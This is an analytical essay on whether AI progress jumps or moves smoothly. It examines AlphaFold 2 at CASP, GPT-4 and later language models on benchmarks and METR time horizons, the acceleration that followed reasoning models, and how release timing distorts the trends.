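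Finally, CASP measures progress only every two years, a gap as large as the lower estimate. A system that was ready in 2019 could not have been tested there until 2020, and nobody outside DeepMind could see whether AlphaFold's accuracy rose gradually between rounds.

The number of years is therefore very uncertain, but AlphaFold 2's score was clearly above any reasonable short-term forecast. Even if the field had repeated its record 18-point gain of 2018, the best score in 2020 would have been about 76.

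### Expectations and usefulness

AlQuraishi, who followed the field closely, had written down his expectations, and CASP14 changed his mind. He regarded AlphaFold 1 as normal academic progress, only faster. In 2018 he warned against extrapolating from DeepMind's debut, since the gain from a company first bringing its engineering skill to a field happens only once. He had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s, so by his estimate AlphaFold 2 came roughly eight years early. He compared it to image recognition reaching its 2020 accuracy in 2012, the year of AlexNet.

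This is better evidence than the "decade" estimate for AlphaGo, because AlQuraishi gave scores and explained his reasoning. But his written forecast, in a 2018 post, covered only the overall fold. He reported his expectation about the details after seeing the result.

Other forecasters thought a breakthrough was likely but probably did not expect anything like AlphaFold 2 as early as 2020. From early 2019, users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave a better than 80 percent chance of a breakthrough in protein structure prediction by 2031, though AlphaFold 2 did not technically meet the question's strict criteria. Their forecast fits the rate view in expecting a breakthrough, but not in how soon they expected it.

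CASP's organisers declared the problem solved for single, well-ordered proteins, but whether the solution came suddenly depends on what counts as solving it. The fold is usually correct at a score above 50, and by that standard Kryshtafovych and colleagues say the field had already solved the classical problem for most targets in 2018. *3D assessment*, the CASP14 slides by Kinch, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, notes that other groups often got the fold right too, and that AlphaFold 2's advantage was in the details. Prediction of correct folds improved rapidly over several rounds, while there was very little progress towards near-experimental accuracy until a large jump in 2020.

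Yudkowsky's argument is about the second kind of measure. In his 2021 published dialogue with Christiano, he grants that AlphaFold 1 foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but argues that only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's structure. A weaker version can come first, as the rate view expects, and still give people little of the benefit.

Early laboratory results support him. Researchers used CASP14 models to help solve three difficult crystal structures during the round, and a later study found that models were good enough to do this for all but two of the targets it tested. The organisers had also thought that reaching such accuracy would require detailed physical simulation, and AlphaFold 2 showed that it did not. But a steady rise in the score from 58 to 85 over five years would have crossed the same threshold of usefulness without a jump, though later.

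Christiano replied that he did not know what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people worked on the problem, but he guessed that its value was fairly small. He held that a project will rarely be worth far more than the research spending behind it, and a high score on a scientific test does not contradict that. Yudkowsky agreed that neither system had yet affected the wider world much, which he blamed on regulation. AlQuraishi also expected little short-term effect on drug discovery, because most of the cost comes in later stages. So in 2021 the case for a threshold rested on laboratory work rather than economic value.

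Low investment, which explains much of the jump in Go, is a weaker explanation for AlphaFold 2. CASP14 drew 97 research groups, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other competitors together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind. But their effort was split among many small, competing teams, and none matched DeepMind's expertise in deep learning. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 128 of Google's AI chips for several weeks, which was a lot of computing power for an academic group but within reach of a large company.

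### After CASP14

Competitors caught up quickly. By 2020, other groups had surpassed AlphaFold 1 and automatic public servers roughly matched it, although DeepMind had never released AlphaFold 1's code. In 2021, David Baker's group reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's, and DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2. The most successful methods at CASP15 in 2022 all built on AlphaFold, according to Nature's *After AlphaFold*.

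The *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in 2024 at least one group predicted the fold correctly for every target, and it calls the prediction of single-domain folds nearly solved. The remaining difficulties included irregular regions and proteins that change shape when they bind to others. Because single-protein scores are near the maximum, they can't show whether the underlying rate of progress stayed high. They give clear evidence of a level shift but almost none about a slope change.

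Protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, are more informative because predictions of them had much more room to improve. Progress on them at CASP14 was small. According to CASP's summary, accuracy then rose enormously in 2022, but the 2024 results suggested a plateau in some key areas of structure prediction. This looks more like one powerful method being extended to a related problem than a lasting increase in the rate of progress, though two rounds are limited evidence.

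The CASP17 results, announced in Rome in late 2026, are consistent with this pattern. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in the Xinhua article *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in single-protein prediction and in several categories for protein complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the best of their candidate structures. The rankings don't show how much accuracy improved, but choosing among existing engines is a much smaller change of method than the one DeepMind made between 2018 and 2020.

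## GPT-4 and the language models that followed

Language models have no equivalent of CASP, because no single test covers their whole history. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that most of the tests on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score had become too easy by the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The record on each test is therefore short, and the evidence for a jump comes from different measurements than the evidence for a smooth trend.

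### The case for a jump

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, is one of the few tests with scores for both GPT-3 and GPT-4. In 2020, GPT-3 answered about 44 percent of the questions correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores of 70.0 percent for GPT-3.5 and 86.4 percent for GPT-4. OpenAI also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a range of exams written for people.

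| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam (simulated) | about 10th percentile | about 90th percentile |
| LSAT, for law school entry | about 40th percentile | about 88th percentile |
| AP Calculus BC, marked from 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature, marked from 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming | below 5th percentile | below 5th percentile |

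GPT-4's best-known result was on the bar exam, but it is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, compared with 213 for GPT-3.5. The gain was about a fifth of the scale, but most human candidates score between those two numbers, so the percentile rose sharply. GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking also relied on a poor comparison group. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) explains that the ranking came from February sittings, which attract many people who failed in July.

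GPT-4's MMLU score gives a rough estimate of how far ahead of the previous trend it was. The best earlier scores in OpenAI's comparison, both published by Google in October 2022, were 75.2 percent for a model tuned for such tests and 70.7 percent for one that wasn't. Measured from GPT-3, the tuned record had risen by about 13 points a year, which makes GPT-4 about five months early. Measured against the untuned record, it was about a year early. Even a perfect score would have been only about two years early, so MMLU could not have shown a ten-year jump.

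Forecasters had also underestimated language models. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest to predict the best scores in June 2022. The forecasters expected 57 percent on MMLU and 13 percent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The actual scores were about 68 and 50 percent, and the forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50 percent until 2025. But these scores came from Google and DeepMind models, months before GPT-4's release, so they show that the whole field was moving faster than forecasters thought, not that GPT-4 broke the trend.

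GPT-4's long lead over its rivals is better evidence of a discontinuity. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score for each model, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's time at the top of the index as a record. In Epoch AI's data, no model passed GPT-4's score of about 126 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, almost a year after GPT-4's release. Opus was ahead by only 0.3 points.

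However, the index can't show precisely how early or late GPT-4 was. Epoch AI gives GPT-3.5, from March 2022, a score of about 119, so the best score rose 7 points between then and GPT-4's release a year later. Models that don't reason at length later improved by about 6 points a year, and at that rate GPT-4 was only two months early. But the best score had risen by about 15 points in the few months before GPT-3.5, and by that pace GPT-4 was late. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also overlap.

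### What OpenAI predicted in advance

The main evidence for continuity is that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance before it had finished training the model. A language model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI trained a series of much smaller models and fitted this curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation was used. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as C grows. The smaller models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

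OpenAI made a similar prediction for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. OpenAI's success in forecasting programming ability matters because Yudkowsky had suggested after AlphaGo that a jump in this ability might be the next warning sign.

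Other abilities were harder to predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well. OpenAI published no advance predictions for the bar exam or the other tests designed for humans, where the most striking gains appeared.

A larger limitation is that the curve relates performance to computation, while a discontinuity is a departure from the trend over time. If a company suddenly spends a hundred times as much on training, its model can match OpenAI's curve exactly and still arrive years ahead of the historical trend. Correcting for this would require knowing how much computation GPT-4 used, which OpenAI did not disclose. The predictions show that OpenAI could predict part of GPT-4's performance, but not that an outsider could have, or that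 GPT-4 arrived when the historical trend implied it would.

### How steady gains can look sudden

A model's test scores can rise abruptly even when its loss falls smoothly. Suppose a question has a ten-token answer and is marked correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. The table shows an imaginary model whose error rate per token falls by about two-thirds each year.

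| Year | Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 74% |

In year 2, someone who saw only the last column would estimate progress at 3 points a year. At that rate, the 32-point gain in year 3 is about 11 years of progress in one, a ten-year discontinuity. But someone tracking the error rate per token would see nothing unusual.

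Scores on multiple-choice tests like MMLU are hard to predict for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. A model can assign steadily more probability to the right answer and still get the question wrong if one wrong option remains slightly more probable. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as that of the right one.

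Sudden gains can still be real. For someone who needs the whole answer, the imaginary model is nearly useless in year 2 and fairly useful in year 4, which is the kind of threshold Yudkowsky has in mind. But people can use the smooth metric to anticipate the gain if someone has already worked out how it relates to the task. OpenAI had done this for most of HumanEval, but nobody had done it for most of the things people use language models for.

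### Time horizons in years

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, has measured the series from GPT-2 onwards. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months.

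Epoch AI compared successive GPT models on this metric and judged both gains consistent with the longer trend. Its figures convert into months as follows:

| Step | Gain in time horizon | Doublings | Progress at the old rate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36 times | 5.2 | 36 months | 34 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25 times | 4.6 | 33 months | 29 months |

GPT-4 was therefore about two months early and GPT-5 about four. These figures depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI trends, reports that METR's newer trend line, fitted to models from 2023 onwards, doubles every 129 days. At that rate, GPT-5's gain should have taken only 20 months, so GPT-5 was nine months late.

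The test is also partly circular, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 are among the models used to estimate the trends they are compared with. A fairer test of GPT-4 would estimate the trend from earlier models only, but METR has measured too few of those to estimate a doubling time with any confidence.

The record is so short and steep that it could hardly contain a ten-year discontinuity. At seven months per doubling, GPT-4 would have needed 22 doublings over GPT-3, a gain of about four million times, to be ten years early. Even if GPT-3 could do only the two-second tasks that GPT-2 could do, GPT-4 would have had to complete tasks that take a person more than a year of full-time work. The lack of such a jump is weak evidence for the rate view, because almost nobody on either side expected one of that size in 2023.

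### The acceleration after 2024

The larger change came after GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems.

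Epoch AI needed a common scale for mathematics questions of very different difficulty. It modelled the chance that a model gets a question right as

σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. When a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, the chance is one half.

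The researchers then fitted eight curves to each metric. The simplest was a single straight line, and the steepest was a hyperbola like the one for warship sizes. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, which allowed both a level shift and a slope change. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later models, added one more data point and repeated the process. Their main score was the error over the next six months, which is a much better test than how well a curve fits in hindsight.

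On three of the four metrics, the two separate lines did best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves that steepen over time did nearly as well, so the study is much stronger evidence that progress sped up than for any particular future rate. The fourth metric, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions AI companies have been training for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

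The three metrics that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Progress may not have sped up as much in writing, judgement and other work that is hard to mark. The cause of the speed-up is also hard to isolate, because companies began using more of this training and more computation per answer at about the same time. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted a bent line to the ECI and found the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. A bent line can't jump, though, so the fit may have placed the bend early to match the higher scores that followed.

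According to Epoch AI, the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year on the ECI, and the best reasoning models by 14. In December 2024 the full version of o1 scored 142.7, while the best non-reasoning model scored 135.2. That gap equals about 15 months of progress at the slower rate, which is more than most estimates of GPT-4's jump but far less than ten years. Since then, the faster rate has mattered more than the initial jump. By November 2026 the record was 174, about 48 points above GPT-4. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken eight years instead of less than four.

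### Releases in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set that record on its release on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder. If the trend starts from Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June, and rises 14 points a year, it reaches about 168 by 9 November. By that estimate, Fable 5.2 reached its score about five months early. This is the clearest case of a recent release departing from the trend, but the departure is small and, as Bogaart and colleagues point out, it is a single data point.

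Fable 5.2's lead over the trend is also close to the limits of the measurement. Recent scores are uncertain by about three points either way, which is equivalent to two to three months of progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, while Bogaart and colleagues give it 169, a difference of about half of Fable 5.2's lead. Lee also shows that the leading model depends on the subject. Astra set a record in mathematics at 170 but trailed the older Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

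Fable 5.2 did not open up a lead like GPT-4's either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, lists it with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the ECI. Hong tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Time horizons are less useful for judging the newest models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was slightly above the trend at a 50 percent success rate, though well within the margin of error, and roughly on it at 80 percent. By April the longest horizon had reached about 17 hours, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant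 to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published for their own internal work, including Google's for Gemini 4 Argon. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A large gap is unsurprising because real work is messier than a benchmark, and it is weak evidence about jumps. More relevantly, he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This covers only five months at one company, but it suggests that part of the acceleration may be limited to tasks that are easy to grade.

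### Release dates and unreleased models

All these public trends date a model by its release, which can be months after the company first had it. OpenAI spent more than six months on safety work between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it. If GPT-4 were dated from the end of its training, it would be at least half a year further ahead of the earlier trend, unless rivals were holding back their models for just as long. METR (2026) had recorded its conclusions about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before publishing them. It already considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

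A delay before release changes the slope of the trend only if the delay grows or shrinks; a constant delay just moves the whole trend to the right. If a company cuts the wait from six months to one over the course of a year, the public sees 17 months of progress in 12, even though progress inside the company has not sped up. A company that holds back several improvements and releases them together can make steady progress look like a jump. More frequent releases can also make progress look faster, because they add more points to the recent part of the graph. Epoch AI checked for this last effect by filling in the days between releases, and its main conclusions held.

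One way around the problem is to study a company's internal data. Researchers spent 11 weeks doing this for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the data included scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia, they found that Anthropic's models had improved by about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI until October 2025, and by about 29 points a year since. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Three months earlier, even the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasting very rapid progress, had given a pace like this less than a 4 percent chance.

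Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speedup to AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

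Even with the unreleased models included, it is unclear whether this was a jump or a steeper trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope about 1.6 times the earlier one, but does not fit a jump alone. If the Mythos jump came mostly from a one-off increase in model size, Anthropic's progress should fall back to the gentler slope over the next few releases. If AI research assistance is the cause, the models should keep gaining at 29 points a year or faster.
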